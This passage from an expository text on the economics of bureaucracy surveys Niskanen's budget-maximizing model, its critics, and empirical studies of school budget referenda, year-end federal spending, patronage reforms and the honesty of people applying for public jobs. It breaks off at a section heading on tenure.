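Economic growth may also favour officials who want the surplus. Wyckoff (1990), in *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, argues that as a country grows richer, a sponsor will tolerate a given percentage increase in the surplus more easily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget, because the surplus is much smaller. For example, a 10 percent raise for America's top military commanders is easier to obtain than a 10 percent increase in defence spending. Wyckoff deduces this from assumptions about what officials want, so it does not establish whether real officials behave as either version of the model predicts.

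### What the sponsor can do

Many critics attacked the model's assumption that the sponsor is almost helpless. A real legislature can examine budgets, compare one bureau with another, and set up watchdogs such as the US Government Accountability Office. Wyckoff replies that monitoring offsets only part of the bureau's information advantage, because it takes time and money. Suppose an inquiry costs 1,000 and recovers 2,500 of the surplus of 5,208. A second inquiry would also cost 1,000 but recover only 800 more, so a sensible sponsor stops after the first and the bureau keeps 2,708.

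The sponsor could also pay by the unit. Conybeare reports the economist Earl Thompson's suggestion that it pay, for every unit, only what the last one is worth to it. If the bureau in Niskanen's example offered 166.7 units, the sponsor would pay 33.3 for each, or 5,556 in all. The bureau could not cover its costs of 19,444 and would have to reduce its offer. At 100 units, the last one is worth 100 and the average cost is also 100, so the bureau just breaks even. This payment rule removes the oversupply even though the sponsor still knows nothing about costs.

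Unit prices can lead a bureau to produce too little. If c were 25, the bureau would get its largest budget, 10,000, by supplying 100 units at 100 each, although a competitive industry would supply 140. Its budget would still exceed its costs by 5,000. Conybeare therefore concludes that a budget-maximizing bureau need not produce more than a competitive market. Niskanen's result requires perfect price discrimination, meaning that the bureau can charge the full value of every unit.

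Miller and Moe (1983) thought it strange that Niskanen's legislature revealed how much it valued every level of output and then let the bureau choose. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, they added a legislative committee that tries to get the best deal it can. The committee pays a flat price per unit, and the outcome depends on which side has to reveal information first.

If the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, the bureau can claim whatever cost brings in the largest budget. In Niskanen's example, the bureau claims a cost of 100 a unit and sells 100 units. The committee pays 10,000 for output it values at 15,000, so it still gains 5,000 even though the bureau has used its information as well as it could.

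The committee does better if it hides its valuation and makes the bureau say how much it would produce at every price. At a price of 90, for example, the bureau can cover the cost of 60 units. It does best to answer truthfully, because promising fewer units would shrink its budget and promising more would leave it unable to cover its costs. Once the committee knows the real costs, it buys 83.3 units for 7,986 and gains 5,208. A surplus-maximizing bureau that could make an all-or-nothing offer would also produce 83.3 units, but it would keep the 5,208.

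This method depends on what the officials want. A bureau that cares only about its surplus would answer like a private contractor and ask for more than its average cost, so the committee would no longer learn the true average cost. The same calculation then gives 62.5 units at a price of about 106. The committee's procedure still limits the bureau's surplus to 977, far less than 5,208, but the public gets less of the service.

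Conybeare objects to Miller and Moe's treating 83.3 units as the best output for society. He follows Niskanen in using the competitive output, 100 units. Which is correct depends on why unit costs rise. If extra output takes more labour and materials per unit, 83.3 is correct. If the bureau has to pay its suppliers more for the same things, the higher payments are a transfer to the suppliers, and 100 is correct. The choice affects how favourably we judge the committee, but 166.7 units is far too many by either standard.

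It is also difficult for a committee to keep its valuation secret, because the bureau can learn something about what the committee will pay from every budget it approves. Miller and Moe reply that committees change their members and priorities, so past decisions are a poor guide. They also think the committee has an easier task than the bureau, since it knows that the bureau wants money and has the authority to change the procedure.

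A flat price also requires something that can be counted. Miller and Moe give the example of military aircraft, including the Harrier at $4.6 million each. Congress can decide how many to buy at that price, but it wants them for security, which nobody can sell by the unit. So Thompson's rule and the committee's procedure would work better for an office that issues driving licences than for a foreign ministry.

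A larger doubt is that legislators may not want the best deal for the public. Niskanen agreed with Miller and Moe that sponsors are not passive, but he denied that they are neutral. If a legislator's constituents pay one four-hundredth of all taxes, an inquiry that takes her months and saves $4 million would save them only $10,000. She may help them more by getting the bureau to open an office in her district.

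Legislators also tend to join the committees that matter most to their districts. Miller and Moe consider an extreme case with three equal groups of legislators, in which the high group values the service twice as much as the middle group and the low group places no value on it. If the high group controls the committee and reveals what it would pay, the bureau again produces 166.7 units. Miller and Moe therefore blame the legislature more than the bureau for excessive spending. But they doubt that such committees are typical, since research on the committees that control spending had stressed their frugality.

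### Rival bureaus

Niskanen's first remedy was competition between bureaus. If a second fire department would supply two engines for 120, the first could not insist on three for 180. He wanted governments to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones take over one another's work, and forbid them to divide the work among themselves. Reformers usually do the opposite and merge bureaus with similar duties, which he thought made the resulting bureau harder to refuse.

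Conybeare adds that sponsors may also compete. A town that wastes money may lose residents and firms to its neighbours, which gives its officials a reason to be careful. This incentive is weaker for a national government, because moving abroad is much harder. It is also weak where many small bureaus share one sponsor, because no bureau is large enough for its officials to think that its own extravagance will ruin the town.

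Niskanen thought competition would make bureaus more efficient but would not stop them from producing too much. Conybeare answers that Niskanen drew this conclusion from an example in which the committee reviewing the bureaus shared their interests. With an independent sponsor, competition should also reduce the excess output. But rival bureaus may spend money on advertising themselves, lose the savings that come with size, or agree not to compete. For some services, such as courts and armies, a second supplier could be worse than a wasteful monopoly.

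Niskanen also suggested hiring private firms. But a contractor without rivals is a monopolist, and in his example a monopolist supplies only 50 units. His other proposal was to pay the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff more when they delivered a given output on a smaller budget. This would reward them for revealing what the work costs, but he accepted that the scheme would need much better measures of output. Otherwise officials could earn the bonus by inspecting fewer bridges or inspecting them badly.

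Niskanen's model defines overproduction relative to the sponsor's valuation, but even a perfect sponsor's valuation would not settle how much a bureau ought to produce, because it may leave out many of the people who benefit. Conybeare gives the example of parkland that residents of neighbouring areas also enjoy. If a town counts only its own residents, it will undervalue the park, and a parks department that pushes for a larger one may bring the park closer to the best size for everyone.

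### Bureau-shaping

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed Niskanen's account of what senior officials want. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he separated the money an agency spends on its own staff, offices and equipment, which he called the core budget, from the money it pays to outsiders or passes on to other public bodies. A welfare ministry might have a budget of 10 billion, of which 9.7 billion goes to pensioners. A 5 percent increase in pensions would add 485 million to the budget but give the ministry's officials almost nothing.

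Dunleavy also pointed out that winning a larger budget takes effort, and that the most senior officials, who are best placed to win one, have little to gain. They can influence ministers, but they are already at or near the top of the pay scale, and new money mostly creates jobs and promotions lower down. Each would therefore prefer a colleague to argue for the increase.

He thought these officials cared more about the kind of work they did. They wanted interesting policy questions, able colleagues and regular contact with ministers, and they disliked managing thousands of clerks. They would therefore reshape their bureaus, keeping a small policy staff at the centre and handing routine work to separate agencies, local governments or contractors. On this theory, a senior official might welcome a reform that cuts his department's budget by half.

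From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine work into executive agencies, while small policy departments remained close to ministers. Dunleavy's theory predicts this kind of change, but ministers had their own reasons for ordering it, so it does not show that officials' preferences were the cause. The theory also does not fit every bureau. In the armed forces, for example, managing large numbers of people is a mark of success, and officers have to make their careers within one service. Niskanen later suspected that his years as a defence analyst had led him to overestimate how much officials in general want larger budgets.

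Niskanen's revised model can account for much of Dunleavy's argument, because officials could use a discretionary budget to buy benefits such as pleasant work and good company. But it predicts overspending, whereas Dunleavy's officials might run a cheaper bureau that neglects its duller tasks. A pensions office that loses its best staff to the policy unit may answer letters more slowly, and nobody could tell from its budget that officials' preferences were the reason.

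### The missing entrance examination

These equations don't depend on how officials got their posts. Niskanen wrote that some of his best friends were intelligent, hard-working civil servants who were sincerely devoted to their organizations. He rejected theories that explained bureaus by officials' special character. He thought officials resemble managers elsewhere and behave differently because they face different rewards and limits. He allowed that people choose jobs whose rewards suit them, so a bureau may attract staff who value comfort and security more than most people do. But he thought the rewards explained both who joined a bureau and what they did there.

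A fire chief appointed because he is a minister's nephew could therefore make the same offer of three engines for 180 as one chosen by a national examination. But the model assumes that he can work out the lowest cost of the engines and judge how much the town will pay. If he is bad at both, he may ask for too little, or for so much that the town refuses.

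## Do real officials maximize their budgets?

Niskanen's theory assumes that officials want larger budgets, that they gain personally from them, and that they can get them. Each assumption could be true without the others. A museum director may want more money and never get it, while a pensions office's budget may double because people live longer, whatever its staff want. The growth of government is therefore weak evidence that officials maximize their budgets.

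### What officials want

For *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan questioned members of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the US federal government, in 1996 and 1997. She compared their views on 15 government programmes with the public's. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives were keener than the public to raise spending on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, the public pension scheme, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

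Dolan accepted that the public is a poor benchmark for judging executives' views on spending. Most Americans think the government is wasteful, yet they ask for more spending when pollsters name particular programmes. The executives also knew more about current spending and what was politically possible. A better test is to compare executives' views on spending for their own department's work with their views on spending for other departments' work. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which were their department's responsibility. They thought public schools, which were outside their department's responsibility, deserved an increase more than those three areas did.

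These answers are hard to reconcile with Niskanen's 1968 model but fit his revised one better, because in that model the discretionary budget also matters. As Dunleavy argued about welfare ministries, higher pensions do little for the officials who pay them out. But Dolan asked about broad areas of policy, and an executive who opposes higher pensions may still want more staff.

Surveys of American state governments asked agency heads more directly about their own agencies. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used eight surveys from 1964 to 1998. Preferences varied widely in every survey, and a substantial share of agency heads wanted no expansion of their own programmes and spending. *From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling, 2020) analysed about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008 and again found a notable number who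 wanted no growth. Both studies cover 1974 to 1998, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

Arapis and Bowling call agency heads who are content with their present budgets "budget minimizers", which is too strong, since these officials aren't trying to shrink their budgets. They also found that how much money agency heads wanted depended on the governor, the groups their agency served, and the state's budget rules and finances. If every official wanted as much money as possible, these factors would affect only how much they could get.

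Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, found that state agency heads who cared about the broad public interest tended to want less growth, whereas Niskanen had expected devotion to the public to make officials want more. Both could be right about different people, since an official who thinks about the whole state rather than one programme may decide that the money is needed more elsewhere, such as on roads.

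All these studies rely on what officials were willing to tell a researcher, and officials may understate how much they want larger budgets because restraint sounds better. An official with a comfortable surplus also has a selfish reason to want no growth, because asking for more money invites legislators to examine the accounts.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found mixed support for Niskanen's theory. Officials did usually request larger budgets, but the evidence that they gained much from them was weak. Even the finding about requests is only modest support for the claim that officials want to maximize their budgets. As Arapis and Bowling point out, officials may request a different amount from the one they want. An agency head who wants 100 and expects the governor to cut every request by a tenth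 will ask for about 111.

### What growth is worth to officials

Salary is the easiest personal gain to measure. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that growth in US federal agencies raised their employees' pay very little. Robert Young's chapter in the Blais and Dion collection also found little connection between budgets and officials' careers. Civil service pay scales help explain this. A growing agency may create more senior posts, but its existing staff must compete for them, and those who stay in the same grade keep the same salary.

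Some pay systems give managers more room to raise salaries. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, describes how the heads of Chilean public bodies can raise the grades of staff on temporary contracts. Suppose an office has 100 such posts at 20,000 each, and four are vacant for half the year. The head uses the 40,000 saved to give twenty people raises of 2,000 each. When he fills the vacancies, the payroll costs 40,000 more than before, so he needs a larger budget. A bigger office has more vacancies at any one time, so its head can do this more easily.

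Chile's budget office limits the number of staff and the total spent on them. In 2020 it also required public bodies to submit their planned raises for approval. Cornejo Rallo concludes that such controls seem to be based on the assumption that officials maximize their budgets. The controls are good evidence of what the budget office fears, but they don't measure how officials would behave without them. The head of a public body who grants raises may not gain any money himself. He may be trying to keep good staff, satisfy their union, or correct what he sees as unfair pay.

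Little evidence therefore supports the idea that officials seek growth to raise their own salaries. Comfort, prestige and power are harder to measure.

### Budgets that voters must take or leave

The best tests of whether officials can get larger budgets come from American school districts where school officials propose spending and voters can only accept or reject the proposal in a referendum. This is close to the all-or-nothing offer in Niskanen's model, except that schools may still have some funding if voters reject the budget.

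Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, showed that the outcome depends on the reversion, the amount a school district may spend if voters reject its proposed budget. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $900 per pupil and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion is $600, she will accept anything up to $1,200, because $600 and $1,200 are both $300 from what she wants. If the reversion is $800, she will accept no more than $1,000. Officials who want the largest budget can therefore ask for more when the reversion is lower.

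In Oregon, the state constitution set the reversion, and in many districts it was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to open. Districts with reversions just below this level proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts with reversions just above it. For example, a district just above the line might propose $840 per pupil, and an otherwise similar district just below it might propose $960.

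Officials also benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, but voters approved almost the same local taxes as they would have without it, so each dollar of aid added about a dollar to spending instead of reducing taxes. This raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent, a much larger effect than the threat of closing the schools.

After losing a vote, most districts cut their proposed budgets little or not at all. Of the 42 that lost the first referendum, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Officials may have expected more parents to vote once schools seemed likely to close. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where voters passed an identical budget the second time,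 after more women with school-age children turned out.

The Oregon estimates fit another prediction of Niskanen's model less well. Because the sponsor pays the full value of the output, its total payment should stay the same or rise when a lower price lets the bureau offer more. In the average Oregon district, the owner of a typical house paid about 38 cents in tax for each extra dollar spent per pupil. If that price fell by a tenth, local spending would have to rise by at least 11 percent to keep the owner's total payment from falling. Ladha and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of only about 4 percent. These voters behaved more like ordinary customers, who buy a little more when the price falls and keep the rest of the saving. But the estimate combines districts where the schools would have closed with districts where they could have stayed open, and the prediction applies most clearly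 to the first group.

Districts with low reversions may also have differed from those with high ones in other ways. A later change in the law allows a better comparison because it altered the rules for the same districts. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district that lost its referendum could still spend at least as much as it had the year before, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low reversion. The change would not have made officials less ambitious, so their earlier success must have depended partly on the rules.

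Not all districts used this power fully. An official who wants the largest budget should ask for so much that the vote barely passes. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) looked for this behaviour in 544 New York districts, 142 of which lost their first vote in 1975. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the middle voter seemed to want. Romer and colleagues had expected ambitious officials to work in large districts. But size is only a rough guide to officials' motives, because voters in large districts may also have wanted different things from their schools.

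None of these studies can distinguish a superintendent who wants a larger office from one who believes that children need more teachers. Both would ask for as much as voters would accept. *Direct Democracy and Administrative Disruption* provides some evidence from Ohio on how much of the money was unnecessary. It compares school districts where voters narrowly approved a tax with those where they narrowly rejected it, which should be similar in most other respects. After a rejection, administrators tried to protect their schools' core work, but spending on teaching fell, teachers left, and pupils made less progress. If these districts had been wasting a lot of money, administrators should have been able to cut the waste first. They may not have had time to do so after a sudden loss, but the result is still evidence against widespread waste.

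### Bargaining with a legislature

Legislators can question officials and change the terms of an offer, so referendum results may exaggerate how much a bureau can get from a legislature. Cornejo Rallo reports a related criticism from the political scientist Terry Moe, that a legislature that rejects a bureau's offer can usually fall back on last year's budget, whereas in Niskanen's model it must do without. Oregon's safety net gave voters the same alternative, and officials lost much of their advantage, which suggests that Moe's criticism is right.

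Officials who want more money may not gain by exaggerating their costs. Gill's *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* describes a model by Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen in which the legislature buys less when the price is higher and may punish officials for lying. Suppose the legislature would buy 100 inspections from an agency at their true cost of 100 each. If the agency claims they cost 110 and the legislature still buys 95, its budget rises from 10,000 to 10,450. If the legislature buys only 85, the budget falls to 9,350. Equally ambitious agencies could therefore behave quite differently, so a theory that predicts the same behavior from all of them is likely to fail.

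### The last week of September

Most US federal agencies have to commit their money by 30 September, the end of the financial year, or return it to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7 percent of the money in the last week of the year, nearly five times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the year had just ended on the East Coast, someone would call to ask whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

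The rush was strongest for purchases such as building repairs, furniture, office equipment and computers. To find out whether agencies bought worse things in the rush, Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large computing projects. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. Projects in the bottom two of five rating groups received 48.7 percent of last-week spending, compared with 8.6 percent in the rest of the year. The difference in the number of projects was much smaller, 10.6 percent against 5.7 percent, so a few large, poorly rated projects account for much of the gap in spending.

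Where the records allowed it, Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office and found a similar fall in quality. This makes it less likely that the fall occurred only because bad managers left their contracts until the last minute. The difference appeared in the ratings given by each agency's chief information officer, while the separate scores for cost and punctuality showed no clear gap. Those scores may not have been reliable, though, because agencies could reset their targets after missing them.

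Liebman and Mahoney explain this spending without assuming that officials want a larger budget than Congress would choose, though it resembles Niskanen's bureau spending its surplus. In their model, Congress and the agency value spending equally. The agency saves some money early in the year in case of an emergency. If none occurs, it spends what is left in September on less useful things, because it gains nothing by returning the money. Officials may also fear that Congress will treat unspent money as a sign that they need less next year, which gives them a reason to protect their present budget even if they don't want a larger one.

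The Department of Justice had permission to carry unspent computing money into the next year. It spent only 3.4 percent of its computing budget in the last week, compared with 9.3 percent of its other contract money. Liebman and Mahoney compared the department with other agencies and estimate that the permission reduced last-week spending by 9.5 percentage points. Its year-end projects showed no fall in quality, though there were only a few of them. These officials were willing to wait when they could keep the money, but that doesn't show they were indifferent to the size of their budget.

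### The whole budget or the surplus?

The best-supported claim is that officials can get larger budgets, but only under certain rules. Oregon's school officials got larger budgets when only they could propose one and voters faced closed schools if they rejected it. The officials lost much of this power when the state made rejection less harmful. Surveys contradict the claim that officials generally want the largest possible budget, although many do want a larger one. There is only weak evidence that larger budgets raise officials' salaries, and little evidence about other personal gains.

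Niskanen's discretionary-budget version fits these findings better than his original model. It can explain why federal executives had little enthusiasm for higher pensions, and why agencies would rather buy furniture in September than return money to the Treasury. But it is harder to refute, because a researcher can't measure a bureau's surplus without knowing the lowest cost at which it could do its work, and the bureau has reason to hide that cost. Officials who want a quiet life, a better service or more interesting work could also produce some of the same results.

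The extra spending in the last week of the fiscal year came to about 7 percent of federal contract money, and contracts made up about 15 percent of all federal spending in 2009. Even if all the extra spending had been wasted, the loss would have been about 1 percent of the federal budget. In Niskanen's example, an official who cared only about the surplus would have kept 39 percent of his bureau's budget. Real agencies may hide much more surplus in other ways, such as employing too many people all year, but that would not appear in the contract records.

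## Does choosing officials for competence make them more or less self-serving?

The contrast between the Song and the Qing suggests that examinations alone do not determine how officials behave, but it does not compare examinations with patronage, the alternative most governments would use. Britain and the United States gave up patronage gradually in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and their records are good enough for economists to compare similar posts with and without it.

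### Governors with friends in London

In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied the governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. They answered to the secretary of state for the colonies, a minister in London who decided where they would serve next. Some colonies paid much better than others, so a governor's income depended heavily on the minister's opinion of him. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same school or university. A reform in 1930 ended patronage appointments.

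Governors with connections in London may already have been richer or lazier than the rest, so Xu followed the same governors as ministers changed. A governor gained a connection without doing anything if a new minister had gone to his old school, and he could lose it when that minister left office.

During the patronage period, while governors were connected, they were more likely to move to a better-paid colony. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after patronage ended.

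Because Xu compared each man with himself, differences in ability or character cannot easily explain the result. A governor who could count on the minister's friendship had less reason to work for his next promotion. The reform fixed this moral hazard by changing how governors got promoted. It did not make them sit an examination, so the study is more evidence against patronage than for examinations.

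The Colonial Office lost revenue, but it is less clear that taxpayers lost, since most of them had no say in how the colony spent their money. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, offers some evidence of lasting harm. Countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today, mainly the indirect taxes that governors controlled most closely. This result is less secure than the one about the governors themselves, because a great deal has happened in these countries since independence.

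### Letters and customs duties

In the nineteenth-century United States, the party that won the presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters and expected them to work for the party and often to give it part of their salaries. After a disappointed jobseeker shot President James Garfield in 1881, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced competitive examinations for some posts and barred superiors from firing employees for refusing to give money to a party.

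The act first covered the largest post offices, and a decade later the government extended it to smaller ones. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) uses this timing to compare offices that had come under the act with offices that had not. An earlier version of the paper covers more than 2,300 cities. After reform, post offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive.

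The improvement was largest in election years. An unreformed office could lose many of its experienced workers when a new party came to power, while a reformed office kept them. Even an honest new letter carrier will make mistakes if he does not know the streets, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping people in their jobs, whether or not the examination had found better ones. Aneja and Xu also found suggestive evidence that partisan local newspapers declined in reformed cities. This finding fits the old practice of rewarding party editors with postal jobs, and it bears more directly on the private use of office than the rest of the study does.

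The same act did much less for the customs service, which collected a large part of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the largest customs districts, where the act required examinations for some employees. The new recruits had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the districts did not become significantly more cost-effective at collecting revenue.

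This is partly because politicians found a way around the examinations. The act exempted the lowest-paid posts. Moreira and Pérez report in a summary for the Cato Institute that the share of employees in these posts nearly doubled. A collector who could no longer give a supporter a clerkship at $1,000 a year could still hire him as a messenger at $800. The collectors, who ran the districts, also remained political appointees. Moreira and Pérez find suggestive evidence that collectors affected performance, so the reform may have left out the officials who mattered most.

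The exemption for top officials cannot fully explain why the two services responded so differently, because presidents also continued to appoint the postmasters of large cities. The difference may owe more to the kind of work. Delivering letters depends on many people knowing their routes, so a post office gains quickly when it stops replacing them every four years. Customs revenue depends more on how much trade passes through the port and on a smaller number of judgments about what goods are worth. A customs district could also spend what it gained from better clerks on hiring more messengers.

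Neither study measures theft or bribery directly, and one of the worst abuses in the customs service ended before examinations were introduced. Senior customs officers in New York received a share of the fines and forfeitures they collected from merchants until Congress abolished the arrangement in 1874, as Nicholas Parrillo describes in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013). The officers then had less to gain from accusing merchants of fraud, although they still owed their jobs to a party. As Weber's account of fixed salaries suggests, a government can remove some temptations without changing how it chooses officials.

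### Careers and contracts in Europe

The best modern evidence on how merit-based careers relate to corruption comes from regions of the European Union. In *Careers, Connections, and Corruption Risks* (2017), Nicholas Charron and three colleagues combined a survey of more than 18,000 public employees in 212 regions with records of over 1.4 million public contracts. The survey asked whether people in the public sector got ahead through hard work or through luck and connections. The contract records showed warning signs of corruption, such as tenders with only one bidder.

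Such signs were less common where employees said that hard work mattered more. Charron and colleagues estimate that governments would save 13 to 20 billion euros a year if merit counted as much everywhere as in Baden-Württemberg, a German region that ranks near the top. They attribute the difference to the separation of officials' careers from those of politicians. If a mayor wants a contract to go to his friend, he needs an official to write the tender so that nobody else can win it. An official whose promotion depends on the mayor will find it hard to refuse. One whose promotion depends on senior colleagues has less to gain from helping and could lose her reputation if they find out.

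The regions differ in many other ways, and honest government may itself lead employees to say that merit counts, so the savings figure is only a rough estimate. A single bidder is only a warning sign, since a remote town may have just one firm that can mend its roads. Still, the study measures something close to capture, and its findings are consistent with the evidence on colonial governors. In both cases, officials served the public less well when their careers depended on a politician's favour.

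### Who wants the job?

These studies mostly concern what officials do after they are appointed. But an examination can only choose among the people who apply, and some jobs may attract honest people while others attract people who hope to take bribes and will not admit it in an interview.

Economists get around this with a task in which people can cheat in private. Each participant repeatedly rolls an ordinary die where nobody else can see it, writes down the results, and earns more for higher numbers. The researchers can't check any single report, but they can compare the totals with what honest reporting would produce. Over 42 rolls, an honest total averages 147 and exceeds 172 only about once in a hundred attempts, so somebody who reports 190 has almost certainly cheated. One person's total of 160 could be luck, but if a whole group averages 160, many of its members must have cheated.

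In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang gave this 42-roll task to more than 600 college students in Bangalore, India. About a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach only one time in a hundred. Students with totals above the median were about 6 percent more likely than the others to want a government job (for example, about 74 in 100 rather than 70). The difference is too small to explain much corruption by itself, but it suggests that government jobs appeal slightly more to students who cheat.

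Lying about die rolls for a few rupees is very different from taking a bribe, so Hanna and Wang also gave the task to nurses who already worked for the government. Nurses who reported higher totals were more likely to miss work without a good reason. The task therefore seems to measure something relevant to at least this kind of misconduct on the job.

Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the ablest applicants would not make officials more honest, because the able students who wanted government jobs were about as likely to cheat as the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 400 of them cheats, and an examination picks the best 100. If ability and honesty are unrelated, about 40 of the 100 will be cheats, so the new officials will be more capable than the average applicant but no more honest. If applicants can copy answers or buy the paper in advance, the examination could even raise the share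 of cheats.

A government could not fix this by giving applicants the dice task instead. The task reveals cheating because participants think they have nothing to lose by reporting high numbers. If a job depended on the result, a dishonest applicant would report a total of about 147, which is what honest rolls would average.

Danish students sort themselves in the opposite way. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), students who wanted public jobs cheated less at a dice game than those who wanted to work in business. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues asked students in Copenhagen to guess each roll of a die beforehand and report their guess afterwards, and paid them more if they reported a correct guess. An honest student would be right about one time in six, so one who claimed to be right half the time had probably lied about two in five of his wrong guesses.

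Barfort and colleagues attribute the difference to money. The students who cheated cared more about pay and were drawn to private firms, which pay graduates more than the Danish state does. They conclude that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants. This complicates the case Ni and Van made, in their study of the Qing, for preventing corruption with better pay.

The results suggest how corruption could sustain itself, although two groups of students cannot represent two countries, let alone all governments. If people expect an office to bring bribes, those willing to take them have more reason to apply, and by taking bribes they confirm the office's reputation. Where officials live on modest salaries, the same people look for work elsewhere. An examination that tests only ability would leave either pattern in place.

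But ambition does not always drive out public spirit. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) reports an experiment that Nava Ashraf and colleagues ran in Zambia while the government was hiring health workers for a new post in rural communities. The recruitment posters advertised the chance of promotion to better medical jobs in some districts and stressed service to the community in others. Everyone hired received the same pay and prospects, so any later difference between the groups had to come mostly from who had applied.

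The posters about promotion did attract some applicants who cared less about helping others. But these applicants also tended to be less able, so the selection panels rejected most of them. The additional applicants who were talented enough to be hired cared about others as much as the comparison group did. They also made 29 percent more household visits, and malnutrition among children in their areas fell by 25 percent.

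*Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, reports a similar result from Mexico, where a government programme offered different salaries in different places. The higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less interested in public service. Neither experiment tested honesty, however. A health worker can care about her patients and still charge them for free medicine, and neither job offered as many opportunities for corruption as customs work does.

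The link between ability and honesty therefore depends on who applies. Selecting for competence can produce more honest officials if the people who want the job for bad reasons also tend to be weaker candidates. It doesn't improve honesty if those people are as able as the other applicants, as they seem to have been in Bangalore.

### How federal employees won tenure

A merit system can also give officials new ways to serve themselves as a group. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, who found that agency growth had little effect on salaries, describe how this happened in the United States in *The Federal Civil Service System and the Problem of Bureaucracy* (1994). The Pendleton Act at first covered only about a tenth of federal jobs. It protected employees from being fired for refusing to serve a party, but gave them no general right to keep their jobs.

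Later presidents extended the act to more posts, often shortly before leaving office. This stopped the next president from replacing supporters they had appointed without an examination. The merit service thus grew partly by protecting people who had got their jobs through patronage.

Under patronage, a federal worker who wanted better pay or a safer job turned to his party for help. Workers in the merit service had no party to protect them, but many expected to stay in government for life, which gave them a reason to organise. Letter carriers formed a national association in 1889. Employees lobbied Congress so persistently that presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft forbade them to approach it about pay except through their departments.

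Congress overruled the presidents in the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912. The act let employees petition Congress and join unions that did not strike. It also allowed managers to dismiss employees only for reasons connected with "the efficiency of the service", and required them to put those reasons in writing. Congress added pensions in 1920, and in 1923 it began to set salaries by the grade of the post instead of leaving them to each department.

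Johnson and Libecap think rivalry between the president and Congress helped employees win these rules. Each feared the other would gain control of the staff, so both could accept protections that prevented this. Employees then defended and extended those protections. Officials could earn more without enlarging their own agency if they could persuade Congress to raise pay for the whole service.

Employees clearly gained from these changes, but it is harder to show that the public lost. A rule against arbitrary dismissal can protect a good tax inspector as well as an idle one. Fixed pay grades stop managers from rewarding friends, but also from rewarding hard work. Patronage employees had been no less political, since they campaigned for the party that employed them and could lose their jobs if it lost. The merit system replaced one organised interest with another that did not depend on a single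 party.

### Choosing one's own employer

Public employees can also vote for the politicians who will supervise them. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent* (2006), Terry Moe argued that this reverses ordinary delegation, in which the boss chooses the employee. Teachers, for example, can help elect the school board that will negotiate their pay.

Moe found that in California school board elections, teachers and other school employees who lived in the district where they worked were far more likely to vote than ordinary citizens. They were also more likely to vote than those who worked in one district and lived in another, which suggests that they voted because their jobs were at stake and not simply because teachers are good citizens.

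Public employees' votes carry the most weight when few other people vote. Suppose 600 of a district's voters work for its schools and always vote. If the school board election is on the same day as a presidential election and 12,000 people vote, employees cast 5 percent of the votes. If it is held alone in the spring and 2,000 people vote, they cast 30 percent. In *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011), Sarah Anzia found that districts with separate elections paid experienced teachers over 3 percent more than districts with combined elections.

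In *Public Sector Unions and the Costs of Government* (2015), Anzia and Moe used two separate datasets on American local governments and found that stronger unions were associated with higher costs. This is good evidence that organised employees can obtain more money. The public may also have benefited, because better pay may keep good teachers and police officers. Showing capture would require evidence that the extra money bought less than it could have bought elsewhere, or that unions had blocked changes that would have improved the service.

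A teacher who got her job through a cousin would have the same reason to vote as one who passed an examination. But selecting for competence usually comes with long careers and protection from dismissal, which give employees time to organise and make it safer for them to oppose the politicians they work for.

### The case for tenure

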